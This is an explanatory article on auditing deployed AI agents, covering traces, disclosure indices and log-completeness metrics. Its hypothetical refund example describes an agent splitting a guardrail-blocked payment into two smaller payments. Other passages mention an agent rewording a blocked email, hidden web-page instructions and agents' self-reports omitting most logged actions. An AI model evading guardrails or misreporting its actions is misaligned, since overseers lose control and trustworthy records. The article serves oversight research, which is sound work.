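# Measuring the transparency and traceability of deployed AI agents, and who should do the measuring

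## What an agent's record contains and what the main terms mean

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over several steps by calling tools or acting on other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and update databases. Agents can also make payments or pass work to other agents, and often no person checks each step. Transparency and traceability concern how much people can find out about what an agent did, what it relied on, and on whose authority it acted.

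*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone then has to establish what the agent sent, whether the rules allowed it, and who is answerable. Nian and colleagues think that in most systems now in use nobody could do this with confidence. They may well be right, but this is a judgement based on open-source projects, and they did not examine commercial deployments.

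### How an agent runs and what it leaves behind

People disagree about what counts as an agent, but the parts are fairly standard. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, lists a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls, and logging.

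A run is a loop. In the email case, the employee types a request. The software around the model combines that request with standing instructions, which set the agent's role and limits, and any relevant memory, which is information kept from earlier sessions. The model outputs a next step, such as a call to the customer database with a name as its argument. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it. Controls restrict this loop. Access limits determine which data and tools the agent can reach, automatic guardrails can block a step, and some steps wait until a person approves them.

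The *trace* is what the system records during one such run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts traces by the component that produces them. The table sorts the email's trace the same way and adds human approvals.

| Part of the run | In the email case | What the trace can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and inputs | The employee's request; the company's standing instructions | Text of both, and the policies in force |
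| Model | The choice to look up the customer before writing | Stated plan and stated reasons |
| Tools | The database query; the sending of the email | Tool name, arguments, result, permissions, errors |
| Memory | A note about the customer from last month | What the agent read, wrote or changed, and when |
| Hand-overs | A second agent writes the draft | Who delegated what to whom, and the messages between them |
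| Human approvals | A supervisor clicks "approve" | Who approved which action, and at what time |

"Can" matters here, because a trace may contain all of this or almost none of it. Nian and colleagues make the point precisely with a small formal model. They write each step of a run as

*s* = (type, in, out, *t*, ctx),

that is, the kind of action, its input, its output, a timestamp, and context such as the approval state or the identity of the caller. For the email, the input is the recipient, subject and body, and the output might be the mail server's confirmation. The *audit record*, the part of the trace that someone keeps and makes available to an examiner, is a pair (*R*, *σ*). *R* is a sequence of entries, each of which captures some fields of one or more steps, and *σ* is whatever protects those entries from later change, which may be nothing at all. What an examiner can recover about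 a step is the union of the fields in every entry that mentions it. So the email's text may survive in one system and the supervisor's approval in another, and the examiner can put them together. If the only surviving fields are the type and the time, she knows that an email went out at 14:07 and has no idea what was in it.

Failed attempts belong in the record too. In a variation that Nian and colleagues give, the agent first tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. An examiner who sees only the database query and the final email cannot distinguish a run in which nothing was blocked from one in which the agent worked around a rule.

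Even a complete log may show only that the agent opened a web page and later called the email tool. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not establish whether the recipient or the text came from the web page, the employee or the model itself, which an examiner would want to know if the web page contained hidden instructions aimed at the agent. They therefore separate records by how they are produced. *Instrumented* records come directly from the software that runs the agent, such as which arguments a tool received. *Inferred* records are judgements that a person or another model makes afterwards, such as that the web page changed what the agent wrote. *Declared* records are the agent's own statements, such as a citation or a stated reason, and are the weakest of the three because a model can cite a passage it did not use.

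Whether the email would have been different without the web page is a counterfactual question, which more detailed logging cannot answer. Someone has to replay the run with the page removed, or track the flow of information while the agent works. Wang and colleagues would therefore keep logging at the level of single steps and spend the rest of the budget on the means to replay runs and on a careful procedure for human judgements.

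The arrangement of agents and people also affects what there is to record. IMDA describes three simple patterns for several agents. They can work in sequence, under a supervising agent, or as a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand over when needed. In a sequence, one agent's output is the next one's input, so the order of events is easy to follow. The order is much harder to follow in a swarm, and an agent's log of its own actions will not show everything that happened. IMDA's scale of human involvement runs from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes. If the person only observes, there are no approvals to record, and any later check depends entirely on the trace. Frequent approvals produce plenty of entries, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that both Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that build agents, regard approval fatigue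 as a core weakness. People get used to the prompts and stop reading them, so a recorded approval is only weak evidence that someone checked the action.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

*Transparency* is how much a given audience can learn about an agent and its behaviour. Much of it concerns documents that exist before any run, such as a description of the agent's tools or the results of its safety tests. An agent can be well documented and still be useless to the person investigating the email. For example, its developer might publish a long and honest account of the agent, while the agent's software keeps no usable log of individual runs. The investigator could then read what the agent is able to do, but couldn't establish what it did on a particular day.

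*Traceability* is how far someone can follow an action back to its inputs, its context and the person or system that triggered it. Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for making the pieces of a trace open to inspection, and call the links between those pieces "provenance". The wider sense is more useful for the email, because the investigator needs those links. Even if the company can trace the email all the way back to the employee's request, an outsider has no good reason to trust the result if the log is an ordinary database table that any administrator can edit.

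That case lacks *auditability*, the property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence for an examiner to judge compliance and assign responsibility. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that auditability makes possible: an examiner can determine whether the system followed the rules and who or what was responsible if it did not. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. Their five conditions for auditability concern the actions, their context, the rules, the responsible parties and the integrity of the record.

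Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The claim is fairly modest, because they define accountability as something an examiner achieves from the evidence. In the everyday sense, a company can be accountable for the email without any log, by apologising and paying compensation. But without evidence it cannot say which part of the system went wrong, or show a sceptic that it followed its own rules. They also answer the objection that better-behaved models will make records less important. They argue that many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals, so even a perfectly behaved model in a badly instrumented system leaves an examiner with no evidence to examine. That seems right, although people would surely need the record less often if the model rarely caused trouble.

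The idea has support well beyond one research group. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio and colleagues, came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and academics. The third of ten principles in a companion report on agents is auditability, which means that "authorised parties" must be able to reconstruct and check an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers are to build the logging, including tool calls, results and the plans that the agent rejected. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, are to configure the logs for their own setting and protect them from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer is to keep the records coherent.

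The phrase "authorised parties" does not specify who is authorised, and the customer who received the email may well not be. Recording "decisions" goes further than recording actions, because the record of a decision consists largely of the agent's stated reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' terms, that reasoning is a declared record, and it has the same weakness as other declared records. The companion report surveys emerging practice, with examples from industry. It is good evidence that experts and companies agree on the aim, but much weaker evidence that the practices work.

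Auditability differs from *observability*, which is operators' ability to see what a running system is doing so that they can debug it. Both rely on logs, but they require different information in them. Software engineers commonly use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs emit about their own operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the model's name and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) are "Recommended" fields, while the messages that went into the model are "Opt-In". These defaults suit an engineer who wants to know why a request was slow or expensive and would rather not store customers' private messages, but the person investigating the email mainly needs the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* was also still unfinished in April 2026, with the status "Development".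 An agent could also be auditable but hardly observable if it wrote a sealed and signed entry for every payment and approval, which an examiner could open on request, but gave its engineers no view of delays or errors.

*Explainability* concerns why a system gave a particular output. Bengio and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes it as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". An operator may have a dashboard showing every tool call, its duration and its cost, and still not know why the model mentioned another customer's refund. Bengio and colleagues also have a related principle, legibility, which requires that people can both reconstruct and understand an agent's planning and choice of tools. A file with a million correct entries could therefore be auditable without being legible.

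*Monitoring* means watching an agent while it works, so that someone can step in. An agent that records a clear reason for each decision may be explainable, but it is unmonitored if nobody opens the file until the end of the month. Bengio and colleagues add that monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. Monitoring and automatic blocking can prevent a bad email, which an audit cannot do, but people still need a record to find out why a guardrail blocked an email or which supervisor overrode it. Monitoring also doesn't imply transparency, since a developer's staff could watch every run live without telling the public anything.

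### Who reads the record

At least five parties might read the record of the email case. The employee who made the request is the *user*, and the company is the *deployer*. An *examiner*, perhaps an outside auditor, may check the company's account. A *regulator* may want to know whether the company broke the law. The customer is an *affected third party*, who never chose to deal with an agent.

No single record suits every reader, because what helps one can be useless or even harmful to another. The user mainly needs a short list of what the agent did on her behalf, early enough to correct it. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's proposal for such an "action ledger", which would let users check an agent's work without approving every step. The deployer's engineers need far more detail, down to the exact arguments of each tool call. Those detailed logs contain private inputs and are a target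 for attackers, as Google's guidance on agents notes, so the deployer cannot simply hand them to the user or the customer.

An examiner needs much of the same detail, and a reason to believe that nobody has altered it. Engineers seldom worry about alteration because they have little motive to falsify records they use themselves. But Wang and colleagues observe that in an audit, the reader of a trace often did not produce it. A regulator may also care less about one email than about a pattern across thousands of runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires automatic logs for high-risk systems partly so that emerging risks can be identified after a product is on the market.

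The customer is in the worst position, because a list of database queries would tell him little and might expose other customers' data. He needs an account in plain language, and Article 86 of the same Act gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". His interests also conflict with the examiner's, because each extra field that makes the email easier to reconstruct is likely to store more of his personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection rules, which require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. They suggest easing it with redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods, but admit that they have not established which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

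Anyone who wants to know whether an agent's record would withstand scrutiny on the day after the email therefore needs to decide what to measure and who should measure it, given that the company whose conduct is in doubt usually also keeps the trace.

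## Public disclosure scores

The company in the email case may well have bought its agent from another firm. If so, it could have checked beforehand how open that firm was. Researchers measure this openness by counting what a developer publishes. It is the easiest kind of transparency to measure from outside because researchers need neither access to the agent nor the developer's permission.

### How an index turns documents into a score

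*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a yearly index of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build agents and other products. It uses 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses. One concerns the default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. Each indicator has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate answer. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use after release.

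The team contacted 23 developers, and seven wrote a report that addressed every indicator. The team compiled reports on six others from websites, papers and regulatory filings. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of developer and indicator, agreed on 89.4%, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each developer received its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. Many contested their scores in emails and meetings before the team published them.

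A developer's score is the number of indicators it satisfies:

*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀₀,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the disclosed information satisfies indicator *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Every indicator has the same weight, so a developer gains as much by naming its computing provider as by publishing the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk tests. It can even earn a point for information it lacks. If a developer trains its model in someone else's data centre and doesn't know the energy use, it gets the point by admitting this and naming the party that does know.

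The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about resources, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, compared with 13.8 out of 30 for the model and 17.8 out of 36 for its use.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. Some of the fall is probably real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. But Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, often with stricter requirements. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored lowest. Stanford University (2025) included a caveat about the new criteria when it announced the fall. Without rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, nobody can tell how much of the drop reflects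 companies becoming more secretive. Differences between companies are more informative. Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2, although both faced the same new rules and wrote their own reports in both years.

The rise in 2024 has a similar problem, because that was the first year companies wrote their own reports, and the reports released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took the improvement as a sign that the index, together with other pressure, makes companies more open. That may have been true for a year, but the number of companies willing to write a report then fell from 14 to seven.

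Adding indicators to any index of this kind makes its scores more relevant but harder to compare over time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, promised both a frame of reference for tracking change and new indicators as the field evolved.

### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the method to agents. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, compared the list with other databases, and consulted two experts on Chinese products. An agent had to pass three sets of criteria as of 31 December 2025:

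- *Agency (all required):* it works with little oversight, pursues a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, can change things in its environment, and handles varied and loosely specified tasks.
- *Impact (any one is enough):* it attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several named industry groups or commitments.
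- *Practicality (all required):* it is publicly available, works without software engineering, and is not limited to one domain.

Thirty agents qualified, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft's Copilot agents. For each one, the team filled in 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider web, and safety and evaluation. They read public material and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. The result is a set of short notes, averaging about 14 words each, with no total score.

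Seven of the researchers annotated the agents. Each took particular categories of fields for every agent, so that one person's standard applied across each category, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They discussed and resolved 37 discrepancies among the 1,350 fields, then used a language model with web search to look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and four of 30 gave substantive comments.

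The researchers found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps are concentrated in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | No public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

In the other 37 fields, only about 8% of the entries are blank. Developers usually describe what an agent does and what it costs, but they disclose much less about how they tested it. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

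Even where results exist, they often concern the underlying model and leave out the tools, memory and permissions that turn it into an agent. Only four systems had a system card (a developer's public report on risks and tests) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies counts two, but its main findings and the website give four. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent. The website's list of 30 products has no entry called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so that card presumably counts toward one of Google's listed agents.

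### Testable levels for each audience

Both indexes give every reader the same information, although the customer who received the email and an auditor have different needs. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, addresses these different needs in IEEE 7001, its standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, and IEEE (2021) lists the final version as an active standard.

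The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Winfield and colleagues name five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience, the scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most achievable. Each level from 1 to 5 describes a property, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of 2021 already had or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some depended on unfinished research.

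For the email agent, the general public includes the customer. The first level above 0 requires that people be unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identify itself at the start of any interaction. If the agent's email carries only the employee's name, the customer will assume the employee wrote it, and the agent stays at 0. An opening line that identifies the sender as an AI agent would meet the requirement. To score higher, the company would also have to warn the customer about the data it collects or records. Many commercial agents might not reach the first level, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they examined.

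How the agent introduces itself matters much less to a safety certifier. At the lowest level, the certifier needs documents that show how the designer checked whether the system meets its specification (verification) and is fit for its purpose (validation), including at least a technical specification. An agent would reach this level if, for example, its developer provided a specification and a report of tests in which the agent had to keep one customer's data out of another's email. The higher levels can require the source code, everything the certifier needs to repeat the tests and, for a learning system, the composition and origin of the training data. A developer that built its agent on another company's model probably can't supply the training data details. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources in the index by Wan and colleagues, so those details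 are unlikely to be public either.

The same agent therefore gets 0 for the public but passes the lowest level for certifiers. Separate levels are more useful than a single score out of 100, because an average of the two would help neither audience. The standard also covers what a system records about its own actions. Winfield and colleagues want accident investigators to have details of the events before an accident and ideally of the system's internal decisions, and they consider an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder essential. Their worked assessments use fictional systems, however, so they don't show whether two assessors would give a real agent the same level.

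### What a good score leaves out

A well-documented agent may still keep no usable log. Even a score of 95 on the model index would not reveal this, because none of the 100 indicators covers whether anyone can obtain the record of a single run. The closest indicator covers whether end users can see the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer.

The agent index comes closer, with a field for monitoring and traces. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning for ten agents, and summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces for six. For many enterprise agents, such as those a company would use to email customers, they could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Their entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is complete. Its traces field lists what a user sees on the screen, which is a summarised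 chain of thought and a list of tasks in progress. An investigator could not learn from it whether the arguments of earlier tool calls still exist, or who could have edited them.

A disclosure can also contain almost no useful information. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents to test their security (penetration testing), but it publishes neither the method nor the results, so readers can't tell whether the agents passed.

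Wan and colleagues respond to this problem with stricter indicators. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, so a developer could earn it with a phrase as vague as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. It also counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the code and prompts are public. These changes can't close the gap in the email case, because the index still assesses a developer and its model. An index could include questions about what agents' logs retain, much as the Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose does for a single system, but someone would still have to check developers' answers against the logs.

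A company with a blank for testing may still test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private, or publish them where the researchers don't look. In the model index, the average score rose by 9.71 points after companies saw their draft scores and clarified or updated their disclosures. When Wan and colleagues also ran an AI search agent on six companies, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. So a blank partly reflects how thoroughly the researchers searched and whether the developer responded to them. Blanks in the agent index are more likely to be misleading because so few developers sent substantive comments.

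Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and reserve "None" for a confirmed absence. They found a documented safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese-incorporated companies, and they caution that the companies behind the other four may have frameworks they don't publish. They acknowledge that they may miss internal evaluations and documents in languages other than English and Mandarin, and they accept corrections through their website.

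Nine agents came with published capability benchmarks, often without matching safety results. A developer that can publish capability results can presumably publish safety results too, and Staufer and colleagues suspect a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise high-level commitments and select the evidence they release. They conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Legislators have begun to impose such requirements for some kinds of information. The case for requirements holds even if the silent developers test their agents in private, because a buyer or regulator can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen. The 135 blank fields out of 240 are good evidence of how little outsiders can check, but they don't reliably measure how much safety work developers do.

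Better disclosure by developers would still not cover what the deployer does. Staufer and colleagues describe an enterprise agent as the joint product of a platform that cannot foresee every use and a business that configures the agent but cannot inspect the model. In the email case, the developer could document every logging option truthfully without knowing which ones the company had switched on. The investigator can find that out only by checking which of the agent's actions appear in the log.

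## Completeness of the action record

To check which actions appear in a log, an investigator needs a list of the actions that matter and a standard for how much of each action the log should record. Nian and colleagues express these requirements in formulas, five of which measure completeness.

### Five measures of completeness

The formulas start from *policy-relevant actions*, which are actions that some rule could apply to, such as payments, database queries, approvals and hand-overs between agents. The list depends on what the agent is for, and Nian and colleagues define it separately from any particular set of rules. Let *P* be the set of policy-relevant actions in a run, and let *F*(*s*) be the set of fields about action *s* that an examiner can recover from all the log entries together. The *Action Coverage Rate* is the share of these actions with at least one recoverable field:

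ACR = |{*s* ∈ *P* : *F*(*s*) ≠ ∅}| / |*P*|

An entry that shows only that some tool ran at 14:07 counts as much here as a complete one. *Record Fidelity* corrects for this. Let *C* be the set of covered actions, and let *N*(*s*) be the smallest set of fields that someone would need to reconstruct what *s* did to the outside world. Then

RF = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ |*N*(*s*) ∩ *F*(*s*)| / |*N*(*s*)|,

where the sum runs over every *s* in *C*. Fidelity ignores actions that are missing altogether. A log with one perfect entry for a run of 100 actions has a fidelity of 1 and a coverage of 0.01, so neither number means much without the other.

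The next two metrics concern the structure of the run. Nian and colleagues divide it into phases, such as an approval or a retry, and call each unbroken stretch of steps in one phase a segment. A segment counts as observed if the examiner can infer from the record both that it happened and which phase it was. *Lifecycle Phase Coverage* is the share of segments that meet this test, and *Gap Burden* is the total size of the rest:

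LPC = (number of observed segments) / (number of all segments)

GB = Σ |*I*|, summed over every unobserved segment *I*

The size |*I*| can be a number of steps or a length of time, as long as the deployer uses the same unit throughout. A phase coverage of 0.9 might mean that the log is missing one step or a thousand, and Gap Burden shows which.

The fifth metric is about rules. Nian and colleagues limit it to *structural policies*, meaning rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". For each rule π in the set Π, the audit record *L* gives one of three answers: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that nobody can decide from this record. The *Structural Policy Decidability Rate* is

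SPDR = |{π ∈ Π : π(*L*) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|.

A rule that the agent broke counts toward the rate as much as one it followed, so a high rate does not indicate good behaviour. Nian and colleagues also define a delay between a violation and the moment when the record reveals it. The delay is undefined for a violation that nobody detects, so a very poor log may have no measurable delays.

The scores also depend heavily on the rules and the list of relevant actions, both chosen beforehand. By convention, a company that has written no rules gets a decidability of 1, because none of its rules is undecidable. A company could also raise its coverage by leaving failed attempts off the list. Anyone who publishes these scores should therefore publish the rules and the list too.

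### A refund as a worked example

Nian and colleagues give no values of these metrics for a deployed agent, so this example is invented. A customer wants a refund of 900 euros. Agent A deals with customers and agent B deals with payments. Each log entry should have five fields: the tool, its arguments, its result, the time, and the account that made the call. Both agents use the same account, so the entries don't show the hand-over from A to B.

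| No. | Action | Phase | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A queries the customer's data | Preparation | All five fields |
| 2 | A reads the refund rules | Preparation | All five fields |
| 3 | A hands the case over to B | Hand-over | Nothing |
| 4 | B looks up the original payment | Payment lookup | All five fields |
| 5 | B tries to pay 900 euros, and a guardrail blocks it | Blocked attempt | Nothing |
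| 6 | B asks for approval | Approval | All five fields |
| 7 | A supervisor approves | Approval | Tool and result ("ok") |
| 8 | B pays 450 euros | Payment | Tool and result ("ok") |
| 9 | B pays another 450 euros | Payment | Tool and result ("ok") |
| 10 | A emails the customer | Notification | All five fields |

The log has entries for eight of the ten actions, so coverage is 0.8. Five of those entries are complete and three have only two of the five fields, so fidelity is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.4) / 8 = 0.775. The run has seven segments, and the log omits the hand-over and the blocked attempt, so phase coverage is 5/7, or about 0.71. Each missing segment is one step long, so the Gap Burden is two steps.

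Suppose the company has four rules for refunds:

- *The sum paid may not exceed the sum approved.* Undecidable. The log has neither sum. The approval request shows how much B asked for, but the supervisor may have approved less.
- *A blocked payment needs new approval before a retry.* Undecidable. The log contains no blocked payments, so an examiner can't tell whether there was one, or whether it came before or after the approval.
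- *The email must go to the address on file.* Decidable. The customer query returned the address, and the email entry shows the recipient.
- *The agents must read the refund rules before they pay.* Decidable. The log keeps its entries in order, and the rules come before the payments.

Decidability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. The log can't show whether the agent followed either rule about how much money went out, even though its coverage of 0.8 and fidelity of 0.775 might look respectable. These averages give a payment the same weight as a lookup of the refund rules, but an examiner would care much more about the payment.

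### Why one missing field can matter so much

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from the records of every step that could provide evidence about the rule. To decide the rule, the examiner needs each required field to appear in at least one of those records.

They admit this is "not a deep result", but in practice it means that more entries don't help if all of them lack the same field. A company could log a million refunds as "ok" and be unable to check whether any of them exceeded the limit for a single refund. It also couldn't check a daily limit or a cap per customer, because all these rules require the amount of each refund.

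The proposition holds in only one direction, because a log may have every required field somewhere and still leave a rule undecidable. For example, if the refund log recorded the sum of B's first payment but not the second, it would have a "sum paid" field, but the examiner could not work out the total.

Software that checks logs can easily get this wrong. Suppose a simple program checks the rule about blocked payments by searching the log for a block. If it finds one, it looks for a new approval before the next payment. If it finds no block, it reports compliance. The block is missing from the refund log, so the program reports compliance when the right answer is "undecidable".

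Whether B broke the rule depends on what the supervisor approved. If she approved 900 euros in total, B did nothing wrong. If she approved one payment of 450 euros, B split a blocked payment in two and sent the second half without approval. The log is identical in both cases, and the program reports compliance in both. A better program would first check whether the log would have shown a block if one had occurred. It can do this only if the company's software records an outcome for every attempt, including "not blocked".

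### What the log can't reveal about itself

An examiner who has only the refund log sees eight entries, and might conclude that there were eight actions and that coverage is 1. If she knows which fields each action requires, she can still calculate fidelity correctly, because it concerns only recorded actions. But coverage, phase coverage and Gap Burden all require a list of what really happened, which she doesn't have.

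Gaps in the log also make verdicts less reliable for the two rules counted as decidable. The rule about the email address applies to every email in the run. If agent A had sent a second email to the wrong address and the log had missed it, the examiner would wrongly conclude that A complied. Even when the log has the fields she needs to reach a verdict, the verdict's reliability depends on how completely the log covers the agent's actions.

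Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their metric doesn't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software could write a marker at the start and end of each phase, and they leave the rest as an open problem. Markers would expose a phase that starts and never ends, but they wouldn't help with a component that logs nothing, since it wouldn't write markers either.

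Completeness is easy to measure when there is a fuller record to compare against. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' own reports of their work with the logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports left out 90.6% of the logged actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. About a third of the 20,641 claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass". Readers most need to check these claims, but an action log is least able to confirm them. Because the study measures omissions against the log, it cannot detect actions that the log missed. Finding those would require another source.

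### Ways to find the true count

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares logging approaches by where, what and how they log. Where they log matters most for counting actions, because a record made outside the agent's own software may include actions that the software left out.

The easiest way to check completeness is to trigger known actions and look for them in the log. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots. Each test scenario introduces a disturbance and lists the links that a complete record must contain. In its worked example, a kitchen robot needs a supervisor's approval to open a certain cabinet. Two robots complete the task. One opens the cabinet without asking and doesn't record any decision about whether it was allowed to, so its record scores 0.6 for completeness. The other gets approval first and records everything,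 so its record scores 1. These scores illustrate the method and are not results from real robots.

A tester could do the same with refunds by requesting one above the limit, which the guardrail is certain to block. But seeded actions reveal only the omissions that testers think to check for, and they might never think of an agent that splits a payment in two. Sample size also matters. If a tester seeds 100 blocks and all of them appear in the log, the log could still miss almost 3% of blocks at the usual 95% confidence level, even assuming that real refunds resemble the tests.

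The examiner can check completed actions against the records of the services that the agents called. The payment provider has its own reasons to record the two transfers of 450 euros accurately, and it has no stake in how the agents are judged. Its records would supply the sums missing from the log. They wouldn't show the hand-over, which took place inside the company, or the 900-euro attempt if the company's guardrail stopped it before it reached the provider.

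The examiner must also match the services' entries to the right run. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example of five actions in a document store and the messaging service Slack, all by the same user and agent within a short time. They look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by the identifiers that tracing software attaches. If the company had processed two refunds for the same customer at once, the examiner might not know which payments to count, even with a perfect list from the provider. Establishing who instructed the agent to make each payment is a separate problem, called attribution.

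Network capture, which records the traffic entering and leaving a machine, can reveal a call to a service that nobody knew the agent used. But most traffic is encrypted, so unless the company decrypts it at the edge of its network, the capture shows the destination, time and volume but not contents such as the amount of a payment. It also misses activity that stays on one machine, which could include hand-overs between agents and their use of memory. Counting connections doesn't give the number of actions, because one connection can carry several calls and one call can take several attempts.

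The most direct method is to put a layer between the agent and its tools that records each call. Nian and colleagues draw on Aegis, a tool which members of the group built. Aegis checks a call's arguments against configurable rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It stores these outcomes as separate states, together with the tool, arguments, output and time, so it would have recorded B's blocked attempt. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Recording every intercepted call therefore seems practical, but these results don't show what share of a working agent's actions such a layer would intercept.

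Mishra and Sharad, who designed a similar gateway, acknowledge that it gets no direct signal when an agent reaches a tool by another route. At best, an operator notices that expected calls to a tool are missing. They leave it to the deployer to force all traffic through the gateway. In their simulations some actions bypass it, but they chose the rate themselves, so it is not a measurement. The gateway can also miss a hand-over if one agent passes a message to another within the same program without calling a tool.

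Merging several incomplete logs gives a minimum for the true number of actions, and therefore a maximum for coverage. The method biologists use to estimate animal populations can also be applied to actions missing from all the logs, but it assumes that every action had some chance of appearing in each log. It multiplies the sizes of two samples and divides by the number of items in both. Suppose the services' logs contain the customer query, the payment lookup, both payments and the email. All five also appear in the agents' log of eight actions, so the estimate is 8 × 5 / 5 = 8 actions, two short of the truth. The assumption fails here because no outside service could have recorded the hand-over or the blocked attempt.

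For refunds, a sensible approach would probably combine an interception layer, regular comparison with the payment provider's records, and occasional seeded blocks to check that the layer still works. An examiner could then give an upper limit for coverage, list the kinds of action she tested, and state that the exact figure is unknown.

### What common trace formats leave out

Even if the log has an entry for every action, its format may not call for the fields that the rules require. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise records of model calls, agent runs and tool calls (*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Each record is a "span", which covers one operation from start to finish. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of many agents, notes that a span for a service call need not identify the person's objective,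 the policy decision, the delegated authority or the sources of the context, among other things. The architecture keeps OpenTelemetry and adds these fields.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compared six formats by running one example trace in each through the same program, which checked for seven properties: the inputs, the policy behind the action, the operator's identity, the authorisation, the model's reasoning, the action itself, and the resulting state.

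| Format of the example | Score | Missing or incomplete, apart from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | 85.7% | Nothing |
| OpenAI Agents | 85.7% | Nothing |
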